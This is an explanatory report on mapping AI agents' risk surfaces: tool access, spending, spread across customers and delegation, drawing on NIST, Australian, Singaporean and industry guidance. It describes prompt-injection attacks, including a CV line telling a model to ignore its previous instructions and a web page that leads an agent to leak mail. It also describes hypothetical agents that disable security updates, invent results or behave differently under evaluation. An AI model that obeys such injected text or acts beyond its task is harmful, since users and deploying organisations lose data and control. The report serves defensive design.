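# Mapping the risks of AI agents: tool access, spending, spread across customers, and delegation to sub-agents

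## What an AI agent is and what its risk map records

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, carrying them out through tools, and reading the results. A tool is a function, such as a web search, a database query or a refund, that the agent can call to read or change something outside the model. An agent can send an email or delete a record itself, whereas a chatbot without tools produces only text, which a person has to act on before anything else changes.

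The harm that an agent's mistake can do therefore depends on its setting as well as on its model. Four features of the setting are the subject here: which tools the agent can call, how much money it can spend, how many customers share the systems it touches, and how far it can hand work to other agents. Each is a risk surface, meaning a feature of an agent's setting that determines how much harm a failure can do. A risk map is a written record of those surfaces, with the limit on each and who or what enforces it. One line of a map might be "refunds up to $50 per order; the payment service rejects anything larger". (NIST, the US standards agency, also uses the word "map" in its AI risk framework, for a wider exercise.)

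### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. The rest of an agent is ordinary software built around that model. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, is blunt about the division of labour: "The model never runs anything on its own." The cycle goes like this:

1. The software sends the model its context: the instructions, a description of each available tool, the user's request, and the record of the run so far.
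2. The model produces either a final answer or a structured request that names a tool and supplies the arguments for it.
3. If the model has requested a tool, the software runs the operation.
4. The software adds the result to the context and sends everything back to the model, which returns the cycle to step 2.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an engineer at OpenAI, follows the cycle through Codex, the company's coding agent. In its example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model first requests a call to a tool named "shell" with a command that prints the file. Codex runs the command, appends the file's text to the context, and queries the model again. The turn ends with a short message to the user, but the main product is the edited file. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and the context grows with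 each one.

The gap between steps 2 and 3 of this cycle is the important place for a risk map, because software can refuse a call there and the model's text cannot override the refusal. But the deploying organisation does not always control that gap. For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers, and the customer's software usually receives the result only after the operation has run. Codex has a sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands, but Bolin notes that it covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. A map that just said "the agent runs in a sandbox" would be wrong about those tools, so each entry needs to name its own enforcer.

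### Credentials, MCP, sub-agents, tenants and prompt injection

A credential is a key, password or access grant that lets an agent use a system. An agent's authority is the set of actions that its credentials and permissions allow. Both easily grow beyond what the job requires. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* gives the example of a calendar bot that can open everyone's meeting data when it needs only the requesting user's. Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote the document in 2026 with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

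Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* defines as an open standard for how language models communicate with external systems. A small program called an MCP server offers one or more tools, and the agent's software sends it calls in a fixed format. For example, a sample call in the project's July release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026) names the tool "search" and passes it one argument, "otters". The project counts close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits, which shows that developers use the standard widely but doesn't measure how many agents are running.

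MCP servers can label their tools with properties such as read-only or destructive. According to a March post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, these labels are hints and are not guaranteed to describe the tool accurately, so an organisation should not copy them into its risk map unless it already trusts the server. As a cautious default, software should assume that an unlabelled tool can make destructive changes and reach the outside world.

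A sub-agent is an agent that receives its task from another agent. A support agent might hand a disputed invoice to a billing agent and wait for the result, as it would with any other tool call. A tenant is one of several customer organisations that share a software installation. If a helpdesk company runs one installation for 200 shops, each shop is a tenant.

Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that causes the agent to follow an outsider's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model complies. This can happen because the loop puts the CV in the same context as the recruiter's instructions, and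 the model has no built-in boundary between the two. It only predicts the next token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes.

The title compares prompt injection with an older attack, in which hostile commands reach a database through a web form. Programmers can prevent that attack completely because a database engine can always treat a piece of input as data. David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix. Detection and training make a successful injection less likely but not impossible. He therefore advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the agent can call.

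### The same model in two settings

The division between model and setting is easiest to see when the model stays the same. In *How are AI agents used?*, a UK AI Security Institute study of public MCP tools, Stein (2026) writes that the model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, and the available tools determine whether that tendency turns into harmful action.

Suppose a model confuses a company's test database with its production database, the live one that the business runs on, once in every 100,000 runs. If the agent has only read-only search, the confusion produces a wrong answer, and an employee spends $50 worth of time sorting it out. If the agent can write to the production database, the same confusion might delete live orders, at a cost of $2 million. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

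Risk has two components, likelihood and impact, and only the impact differs between these two agents. The expected loss is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its cost, added up over all of them. With a single bad outcome the sum is short:

| Setting | Probability per run | Greatest possible loss | Expected loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only search | 1 in 100,000 | $50 | $0.0005 |
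| Write access to production | 1 in 100,000 | $2,000,000 | $20 |
| Write access, with a model that errs a tenth as often | 1 in 1,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $2 |
| Write access to one table only, with the original model | 1 in 100,000 | $10,000 | $0.10 |

A better model cuts the expected loss and leaves the greatest possible loss where it was. A narrower permission cuts both.

A risk map starts with the greatest possible loss, mainly because probabilities are hard to establish. An organisation can use tests to estimate how often an agent makes mistakes without an attacker's involvement. Prompt injection has no stable success rate, since an attacker can keep rewording the text until an attack works. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies add that agents may behave differently during evaluation, so even a careful test can underestimate failure rates. The greatest possible loss depends on permissions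 and spending caps, which an administrator can look up.

A list of worst cases does not tell an organisation which agents are worth running, because almost any useful agent has an alarming worst case. The organisation also needs at least a rough estimate of likelihood. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asks for both impact and likelihood in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework lists factors that raise impact, including access to sensitive data, permission to write as well as read, and actions that are hard to reverse. It separately lists factors that raise likelihood, including the complexity of the task and the agent's freedom to plan its own steps. Access to external systems is on both lists because outside text can carry a prompt injection, and an agent with an outside connection can leak data through it.

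IMDA also reports how one company, Dayos, sorted its internal IT requests this way. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step, but not on how often the agent goes wrong. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. Another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, need an engineer's approval before the agent acts. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and production deployments.

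Read-only access can still cause harm. An agent that can read customer records can disclose them, and some tools that are low-risk on their own become dangerous when combined.

### Least privilege and blast radius

The idea of limiting what a component can do, however likely it is to fail, is much older than language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The paper's glossary separates permission to read from permission to write. It also defines "propagation" as when someone with access to an object authorises access for someone else, which is close to what an agent does when it delegates.

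ASD's ACSC and its partners describe what happens without least privilege. An organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches on company devices. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. With write access to only the files that patches need, it could not have deleted the logs, however the insider phrased the request.

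The principle is harder to apply to agents than to the programs of 1975. An administrator can list what a payroll program needs because it performs the same operations every month, but an agent works out its steps as it goes, so nobody knows beforehand everything it will need. IMDA acknowledges that most authorisation systems grant fixed permissions, while agents in complex settings need permissions that change with the task. In practice, an organisation has to choose between an agent that sometimes lacks a permission it needs and one that always has permissions it doesn't need.

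"Blast radius" is a term from the engineering of large online services for the systems, data and people that one failure can affect. *Transforming monoliths with cell-based architecture*, a talk for Amazon Web Services (AWS) by Begg and Kang (2025), defines it as the maximum impact of a system failure or a faulty change, so it refers to the worst case rather than the average. Google's engineering handbook on secure and reliable systems compares limiting the blast radius to dividing a ship into compartments so that one hole in the hull doesn't sink it. Very small compartments are complex to manage, while a single compartment around an entire server is simple but protects much less.

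### The four surfaces and their units

A limit is only useful if someone can check it, so each surface needs a unit.

| Surface | What the map records | Unit | Example entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool access | The actions the agent can carry out | A set of actions, each with the system it affects | Read any order; change the address on unshipped orders |
| Cost exposure | The most money the agent can spend or commit before something stops it | Money per run and per day | $2 per run, $400 per day |
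| Spread across tenants | The customers that one failure can affect | Number of customers | 1 of 200 |
| Delegation | How far and how widely the agent can hand off work | Depth and fan-out | Depth 1, fan-out 3 |

The risk map records tool access as the set of actions an agent can take, because a count of its tools would be misleading. Stein separates narrow tools, such as one that only sends cryptocurrency, from general ones, such as one that operates a computer through mouse clicks. An agent with that one general tool can do more than an agent with twenty narrow ones, because it can do almost anything a person can do at the computer. Stein also sorts tools by their direct effect: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model.

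Cost exposure covers the fees for the model's tokens and any money the agent commits through its tools, for example by issuing refunds or renting servers. It needs one figure for each run and another for the total, because a cap on each run doesn't limit the number of runs. At $2 a run, 5,000 runs cost $10,000. Some tools can ask for confirmation before they act. The latest version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes it easier for a tool to do this in the middle of a call. In the MCP announcement, the database company Supabase welcomes the change as a way to have users confirm the cost of a new project before its tools create one.

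The map should record spread across customers as a number of customers, though engineers often give a percentage. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* explains that a failure in a typical shared application affects 100% of customers, and that splitting the same service into ten isolated copies, or cells, leaves 90% of requests untouched when one cell fails. Begg and Kang work through a case with five customers and a blast radius of 20%, which is one customer. For a service with 5,000 customers, 20% would be 1,000. Cells also don't help much if the agent's credential works in all of them. Google's handbook makes the same point about ordinary software, where an intruder who takes over one program can reach everything its credentials open.

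The risk map records delegation as two numbers, depth and fan-out. Depth is the number of successive hand-offs from the first agent, which is at depth 0, to the last sub-agent. Fan-out is the number of sub-agents that one agent starts. Even small values can produce many agents. With a fan-out of 3 and a depth of 2, one request can involve 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 agents. Some systems create sub-agents without human involvement, so the designer may not know either number in advance unless software enforces a maximum.

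### Action-space and autonomy

IMDA separates two properties that people often run together when they call an agent "powerful". Action-space is the range of actions an agent can take, and it depends on the agent's tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to pursue a goal, and it depends on the agent's instructions and on how closely people are involved. The framework illustrates the difference with four versions of a software engineering agent:

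| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Lists the files in a directory; needs approval to read one | Browses the web and modifies files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file; cannot write or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys the result independently |

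A risk map mostly covers the horizontal direction in this table. Tool access is nearly the same as action-space, and the other three surfaces describe how far an action's consequences can reach. Autonomy appears in the map only where a person's approval is the limit on an action. Approval deserves less confidence as a limit than withholding the permission altogether. IMDA warns of automation bias, the habit of trusting a system too much because it has worked well before, and an approver who has accepted several hundred good proposals may not read the next one closely. Instructions in the prompt are weaker still, since an agent can lose track of them or an attacker can get around them. IMDA advises using access controls that make a forbidden call impossible, and adding monitoring or human review where only a softer limit is available.

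The risk map does not cover the model's behaviour, such as how often it misreads a request, takes a shortcut or gives a false account of its own work. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical agent with the goal of maximising a server's uptime, which disables security updates because they require restarts. Tests would be needed to find out whether a given model would do this. The risk map for that agent would record that it has permission to disable updates, on how many servers, and whether anything would stop it.

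## What official and expert guidance asks organisations to map

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central chapter of the US standards agency's AI Risk Management Framework, predates most AI agents. It divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" sets up policies and responsibilities, "map" establishes the context in which a system will run and the resulting risks, "measure" tests and tracks those risks, and "manage" deals with them. The framework is voluntary, and organisations can pick the parts that suit them.

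Map comes early because organisations use its results to decide whether to build or deploy the system at all. NIST also says the work is hard because the people in charge of one part of an AI system often cannot see or control the other parts. An organisation whose agent calls another company's MCP server is in that position.

### Where the four surfaces fit in NIST's Map function

The Map function has 18 subcategories, each describing something an organisation should know or write down. None of them mentions tools, tenants or delegation, so the matches in this table are interpretations. The second column uses NIST's wording, and the example entries are invented.

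| Subcategory | NIST's wording | Surface | Example entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP 2.2 | "how system output may be utilized and overseen by humans" | Tool access | Address changes run without review |
| MAP 3.2 | "Potential costs, including non-monetary costs" | Cost exposure | At most $400 per day |
| MAP 3.3 | "Targeted application scope is specified and documented" | Tool access, delegation | Order questions only; one billing sub-agent |
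| MAP 3.5 | "Processes for human oversight are defined, assessed, and documented" | Any limit that relies on approval | A supervisor approves refunds over $50 |
| MAP 4.1 | "mapping AI technology and legal risks of its components" | Tool access | The courier's MCP server receives customer addresses |
| MAP 4.2 | "Internal risk controls for components of the AI system" | All four | The payment service rejects larger refunds |
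| MAP 5.1 | "Likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact" | Spread across tenants | 1 of 200 shops |

MAP 4.2 is the closest match to a line in a risk map, because it covers the control as well as the risk. MAP 3.2, which deals with costs, is a looser match. It covers costs from a system's normal functioning as well as from its errors, so it would include the bill an agent runs up by working correctly when ten times the usual number of customers write in. But it calls only for examining and documenting such costs, whereas a risk map must also record the cap on them.

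Under MAP 5.1, organisations should estimate likelihood as well as magnitude. NIST suggests basing both estimates on past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. A newly assembled agent may have few close precedents, which is one reason to start with the greatest possible loss. Under the framework's measure function, an organisation should document any risk that it cannot or will not measure, which could reasonably include the success rate of future prompt injections.

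### What NIST had issued on agents by December 2026

NIST is revising the 2023 framework. Its separate work on agents during 2026 dealt mostly with identity and permissions, and much of it is unfinished.

In February 2026, NIST launched a programme to help agents work securely and across different systems, with *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The same month, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a list of open questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. One is how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. Another is how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, each of which might be harmless on its own.

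NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on more than 600 responses, describes several bad habits that organisations are repeating with agents. People give agents their own passwords, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted. Developers give agents long-lived keys that open an entire service, and leave those keys in configuration files and logs where others can find them. Even an agent with tightly limited permissions might come across a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access.

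A risk map should therefore cover both the credentials that an administrator granted and any others left in the files and systems that the agent can read. The agent could use these other credentials to obtain more authority than it was granted.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October with ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary and revocable access. It should not be able to alter the record of its actions. The principles also separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try, so the software around the model enforces the limit. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles. A practice guide with worked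 examples is still to come.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), also from October, concerns agents that exceed their limits without an attacker's involvement. NIST published it jointly with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. It calls AI "super intelligence", as an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to do. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks, but may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

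Several of the practices would produce entries for a risk map. An organisation should limit each agent's tools and data to what the task requires, restrict its network access to an approved list where possible, and confine communication between agents to the intended channels. It should also expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. The map should not count a database as out of bounds if the only barrier is that nobody has told the agent its address.

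The three agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. This definition excludes harm from prompt injection. Deployers have to plan for control incidents and prompt injection, and the agent's permissions limit how much damage either can do.

The most detailed NIST guidance would be the control overlays, which adapt its long catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. On October 20, 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed the single-agent and multi-agent overlays as proposed use cases and offered an annotated outline only for predictive AI.

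### The six-agency guidance and its low-risk rule

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 by ASD's ACSC and its partners, gives more specific advice. It sorts the risks into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. It illustrates each with an invented scenario, and most of the scenarios involve more than one risk surface.

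In the privilege scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can then do everything the agent can, including approve payments. The audit logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted agent. If the company had mapped the risk of each tool separately, it would have rated the minor tool as low-risk.

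In the design scenario, a support agent that looks up customer accounts checks its permissions when it starts and relies on that result from then on. An attacker compromises a scheduling component, uses the old permission decisions to reach sensitive account functions, and then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The map would need to record what each permission allows and when the software checks it. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend checking permissions on every request.

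A structural failure can start without an attacker, when agents keep replanning and handing each other vague subtasks until the extra tool calls strain the system. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. Delegation can also raise costs, since each unnecessary hand-off can start another series of paid calls. In the accountability scenario, which also involves a chain of agents, a payment goes wrong and fragmented logs make it hard to establish which agent caused the error. Behaviour, the remaining category, is mostly a matter for testing the model.

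The agencies recommend controls that roughly correspond to all four surfaces. For tools, they suggest an approved list that specifies names and versions. For spending, they suggest rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks. They recommend isolation and segmentation to limit how far damage can spread, and they suggest that each delegation have an expiry time and a record of who granted what. They also want designers or operators, never the agent itself, to decide which actions need human approval.

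Their broadest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They add that simplifying or abolishing a repetitive process may be safer than giving it to an agent. The argument for such a strict rule is that evaluation methods and security standards are immature, so an organisation cannot yet demonstrate that an agent is safe enough for sensitive work. However, the rule excludes many of the jobs companies want agents to do, including customer support that involves personal data.

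The rule is also hard to apply without a map, because an agent with a low-risk task can still be risky, as the agencies' example of the over-privileged calendar bot shows. An organisation needs to assess the authority it gives the agent rather than rely on the name of the task.

### Singapore's factors and company cases

Singapore's IMDA leaves more room for judgement in its framework. Its May 2026 revision, which followed feedback from more than 60 companies, added two factors for assessing likelihood: whether an outside company provides or operates the agent, and how complex the overall system is. The factors for assessing impact include how much error the task can tolerate, how many business processes depend on the agent, and whether the agent keeps sensitive data in memory between sessions.

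In a case study of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA recommends using several agents with narrow roles instead of a single "all-powerful" one. This gives each agent fewer tools but creates more hand-offs, and IMDA's own framework counts multiple interacting agents as a source of complexity that makes failure more likely. The trade-off is probably worthwhile when the agents have separate credentials and few ways to call each other. If they all share a credential, splitting the work among them adds hand-offs without reducing what any of them could do.

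The company cases show how organisations turn such factors into rules. Dayos lets its agent close the simplest IT requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of them every two weeks. The company reports that the agent replaced its previous ticketing software in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licences.

Dayos includes password resets and access requests in this group partly because it considers them fully reversible. The action can be reversed, but its consequences may not be. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can lock the account again, but the impostor keeps any files already copied. When mapping risks, organisations should judge reversibility by what someone could do before anyone notices the mistake.

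MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels of agency based on their permissions, data and the amount of human oversight. Agents at the lower levels get a quick approval, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those at higher levels can require a review by the company's systems architects. MSD is also building software to enforce policy while agents run, and wants it in place before allowing the higher levels of autonomy.

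MSD has a simpler rule for agents that come inside a supplier's product. By default, they can act only within that product. MSD reasons that each supplier has tested its agent on its own platform, but perhaps nobody has tested how the agent acts across several. This boundary is also easy to describe in a risk map and to check.

At Bank of Singapore, part of the OCBC group, agents draft memos on the sources of clients' wealth. Each agent has a narrow task, such as extracting figures or checking a draft, and starts only when a predefined workflow triggers it. People make the final decisions. The agents have very little power to act, but they handle tax returns and property records, so they would presumably fail the six agencies' test of non-sensitive work.

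IMDA adapted part of its description of an agent's components from the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework of GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. The framework starts with capabilities, such as running code or making transactions, and attaches risks and controls to each. This helps organisations with many agents, because two agents that can both make payments need many of the same controls.

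### Profiles, drafts and the EU code

Other groups have adapted NIST's framework to agents without waiting for the revision. The University of California, Berkeley has published a profile (a version of the framework for a particular kind of system) that applies NIST's functions to agentic AI. A draft from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, emphasises the structure of the deployment more. It proposes an inventory of tools, a consequence graph and an analysis of topology (the pattern of connections in a system).

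The two analyses would complement a simple list of tools. A consequence graph for a support agent might connect "change delivery address" to "parcel goes to the wrong person", a risk that the tool's name alone doesn't reveal. A topology diagram would show that a support agent with no refund tool can still cause a refund if it can call the billing agent. The Alliance's draft is a proposal, not an established standard.

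The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) lists access to tools, the number of business users and interactions with other AI systems as sources of systemic risk, which means large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. But the code is for the companies that provide those models. It contains no instructions for a retailer, for example, to map its own deployment of an agent built on one of them.

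The table compares five sets of guidance by surface.

| Guidance | Tool access | Cost exposure | Spread across tenants | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, Map function | Scope of use; third-party components | Costs of errors and of normal functioning | Magnitude of impact | No specific entry |
| NIST, agent identity | Narrow, short-lived access | No specific entry | No specific entry | Authority narrows as it passes on |
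| ASD's ACSC and partners | Approved tools and versions | Rate limits | Isolation and segmentation | Expiry times and recorded grants |
| IMDA | Minimum tools and data | Approval for larger purchases | Self-contained environments | Non-transferable authority by default |
| EU code | Access to tools | Access to computing power | Number of business users and end users | Interactions with other AI |

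The guidance pays least attention to how a failure could spread across customers. Segmentation and self-contained environments would help contain a failure, but neither recommendation requires organisations to work out how many customers a single credential can reach. The EU code counts the users of a model rather than the customers exposed through one credential. IMDA's impact factors include the number of business processes an agent supports, but not the number of customer organisations. This is probably because most of the guidance is written for companies that deploy an agent for their own use. A software supplier that runs one agent system for 200 companies has to add customer reach to its risk map itself.

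The guidance also lacks detail on cost exposure. A rate limit controls how fast an agent spends, but not the total. An agent limited to ten calls a minute, at five cents each, can still spend $720 in a day.

### Machine-readable records

Most of these guides don't specify a format for the record, and many organisations would naturally use a document or spreadsheet. Either can go out of date as soon as a developer adds a tool. AgentRiskBOM offers a machine-readable alternative. It applies the idea of a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program, to the risks of an agent.

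The main benefit of such a format is that other software can check it. A company could compare the approved record with the agent's live configuration every night and block the agent if it has acquired a new tool or a broader credential. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a similar comparison for identities, in which the organisation regularly checks its registry of agents against the agents actually running.

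The AgentRiskBOM paper reports 100% coverage on 13 agents, measured against risk categories that the format's developers chose themselves. This shows that the format can represent the risks they had in mind, but not that those categories include the next serious failure or that an organisation using the record would have fewer incidents. A stronger test would take incidents the developers had not seen and check whether records made beforehand contained the permission or connection that caused the harm.

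### Do the profiles still centre on the model?

Researchers at Stanford have criticised profiles of this kind for remaining centred on the model. NIST's original text gives this criticism some support. The examples of AI tasks and methods in MAP 2.1 are classifiers, generative models and recommenders, and under MAP 2.2 organisations describe the system's "knowledge limits". An organisation could complete both items thoroughly without discovering that its agent can delete a production database. Adding the word "agent" to such items doesn't fix this, because they still leave out the permissions and connections around the model.

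The best reply is that the framework's structure is broader than its examples. Under Map, NIST asks organisations to establish context, including the deployment setting, and to consider third-party components and their controls. Its playbook of suggested actions also covers the operational environment and the roles of the people who oversee the system. An organisation can record all four surfaces under these headings, as the earlier table does, without changing the framework.

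That reply works better as a defence of the framework than of the way organisations are likely to use it. Someone who already knows to ask about shared credentials can record the answer under the Map subcategories, but nothing in them prompts anyone else to ask. The criticism applies less to the newer guidance on agents, which is largely about credentials, tool permissions and the boundaries between systems.

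### Does mapping reduce harm?

Expert guidance is good evidence of which failures experienced security staff expect and which controls they consider practical. Agreement between agencies adds some weight, but less than the number of agencies suggests, because CISA and the NSA contributed to both the six-agency guidance and the October practices, and both documents draw on many of the same older principles. The agencies' scenarios are hypothetical, so they explain how a failure could happen but don't indicate how often it does.

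Guidance of this kind rarely includes a test of whether mapping reduces harm. A study could compare similar deployments with and without an enforced risk map, measuring incidents, losses and useful work completed. It would need to measure useful work because an agent with no permissions would cause few incidents but get little done. It would also need to separate the effect of the map from the effect of the limits, since an organisation could write an accurate map and leave every dangerous permission in place.

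The company cases don't fill this gap. They are the companies' own reports on controls they chose, with no comparison group. Dayos is well placed to supply part of the evidence, because its fortnightly audits should show how often the agent makes mistakes on requests that no engineer reviewed. The published case gives the savings on licences but not the error rate.

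## Working out what an agent can do from its tools

Mapping tool access starts with a list of every tool the agent can call. For each one, the map records whether it reads, writes or executes, whether anyone can undo its effects, and which credential it uses. A writing tool makes a change that its developer defined, such as cancelling an order. An executing tool runs commands that the model composes, so its effects are much harder to list. Here is an invented list for an office assistant:

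| Tool | Kind | Can anyone undo it? | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search mail | Read | No, if the agent shows a message to the wrong person | The employee's mail login |
| Fetch web page | Read | No, if the request itself gives something away | None |
| Send message | Write | No | The employee's mail login |
| Delete calendar event | Write | Yes, for 30 days | One account that opens every calendar in the office |
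| Run script | Execute | Depends on the script | Anything the server's account can use |

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that searching tickets, changing records and administering the ticketing system carry different risks, even if one connection offers all of them. An update can also add a write action to a read-only connection, and OpenAI recommends blocking such actions until the tool's owner has reviewed them.

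The next step is to trace what the agent can reach by using one tool's output in another:

1. Write down everything the agent can read or change with its tools as they stand.
2. Look through that material for anything another tool would accept, such as a password, a link or a customer number.
3. Add whatever those items open.
4. Repeat until a pass adds nothing new.

For example, the office assistant's tool list doesn't include the company's travel-booking site. But if the site lets people sign in through an emailed link, the assistant can find the link with its mail tool and open it with its web tool, so the map should include the employee's bookings.

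OpenAI uses "reachable surface" to mean all the data, actions and destinations available to an agent, and "maximum completed effect" to mean the most consequential thing the agent can finish before another person or system has to make a decision. If an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies, and a person approves each one, the approval limits what the agent can send. But the agent has already read the cases, and the approval doesn't close any other route by which the data could get out.

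### The confused deputy

The credential column matters because an agent can misuse its authority without anyone stealing a password. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case, which took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into runnable form, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff gave the compiler permission to write to SYSX so that it could record statistics there, but the directory also held the billing records. One user named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

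The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. The compiler held some authority from the user and some from Tymshare, and could not specify which it was using for a particular write. Hardy considers the obvious fixes. Banning the billing file's name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and banning the whole directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there.

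Hardy preferred a "capability", a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would keep its own capability for the statistics file. A user without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became unsafe when the staff added a permission for an unrelated feature. To notice this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Similarly, when an administrator widens the permissions on an agent's credential, every tool that uses that credential needs to be reviewed again.

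An agent becomes a confused deputy when it acts for a user who has fewer rights than it does. Suppose a personnel assistant can read every salary record, and a junior employee asks it what the head of sales earns. Telling the agent to reveal only what the employee is cleared to see may fail if the employee is persuasive enough. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports a better approach from Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which is to run the database query with the employee's own permissions so that the forbidden records never enter the model's context. IMDA has a similar rule of thumb, that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have.

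For each request, the agent should be able to do only what both its own permissions and the user's allow. This solves the salary problem but does little against prompt injection. When an outsider's email hijacks a mail assistant, the assistant is still acting for the mailbox's owner, who is entitled to read and send everything in it.

### How three tolerable tools allow a leak

An assistant might have up to three abilities: reading private mail, reading outside web pages and sending messages. In this simplified example, the mail tool shows only messages from colleagues, and the web tool sends nothing out because it returns stored copies of pages.

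| Abilities | A bad outcome |
|---|---|
| Read mail | The employee gets a wrong summary |
| Read web pages | A hostile page misleads the employee |
| Send messages | The assistant sends something embarrassing |
| Read mail and web pages | A hostile page distorts a summary of private mail, which only the employee sees |
| Read mail and send messages | The assistant sends a private detail to the wrong person by mistake |
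| Read web pages and send messages | A hostile page makes the assistant send spam |
| All three | An outsider chooses what to take from the mailbox, and receives it |

With all three, the leak takes only a few steps. The employee asks the assistant to research a supplier. A page about the supplier contains hidden text instructing AI agents to find the company's latest price offer and send it to a certain address. The assistant reads the page, searches the mail and sends the message. Each call uses a valid credential for a permitted action, so checking each call individually would reveal nothing wrong.

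In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could carry stolen data. Willison is the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection".

These properties belong to the whole agent, and a single tool can have more than one. A real mailbox accepts messages from strangers, so a tool that reads it supplies both private data and untrusted content. A web tool that can open any address can also send data out, because the agent can put the data in the address. An agent that can search mail and fetch live web pages can therefore leak data even without a tool for sending messages. Willison describes a GitHub MCP server that had all three properties because it could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code, and publish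 proposed changes.

Willison has collected dozens of reports of such leaks in commercial products. The suppliers usually fixed them by blocking the route by which data left, which suggests that outward communication is often the easiest of the three capabilities to remove. These fixes don't help people who combine tools from several suppliers themselves. Willison advises them to avoid the combination entirely, and distrusts filters that promise to catch 95% of attacks.

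### The Rule of Two, and what both rules leave out

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An agent that reads complaints from the public and can delete customer accounts might follow a hostile instruction in a complaint and delete every account, without any data leaving the company.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case by widening two of the properties. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an agent no more than two of the following within a session:

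- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three requires supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. In Meta's example, an email assistant could meet the rule in three ways. It could read mail only from trusted senders (B and C), work in a test environment with nothing sensitive (A and C), or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (A and B). An agent can also change pairs partway through a session. It might do research on the open web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

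The two rules give different answers for some agents:

| Agent | Has the trifecta? | Rule of Two properties | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all incoming mail and can reply to anyone | Yes | A, B, C | An outsider steals private mail |
| Reads public complaints and can delete accounts, but cannot send anything out | No | A, B, C | An outsider has accounts deleted |
| Reads the web and posts from a company's public account | No | A and C, or all three | An outsider chooses what the company posts |
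| Takes instructions only from staff and changes production systems | No | B and C | The agent deletes live data by mistake |

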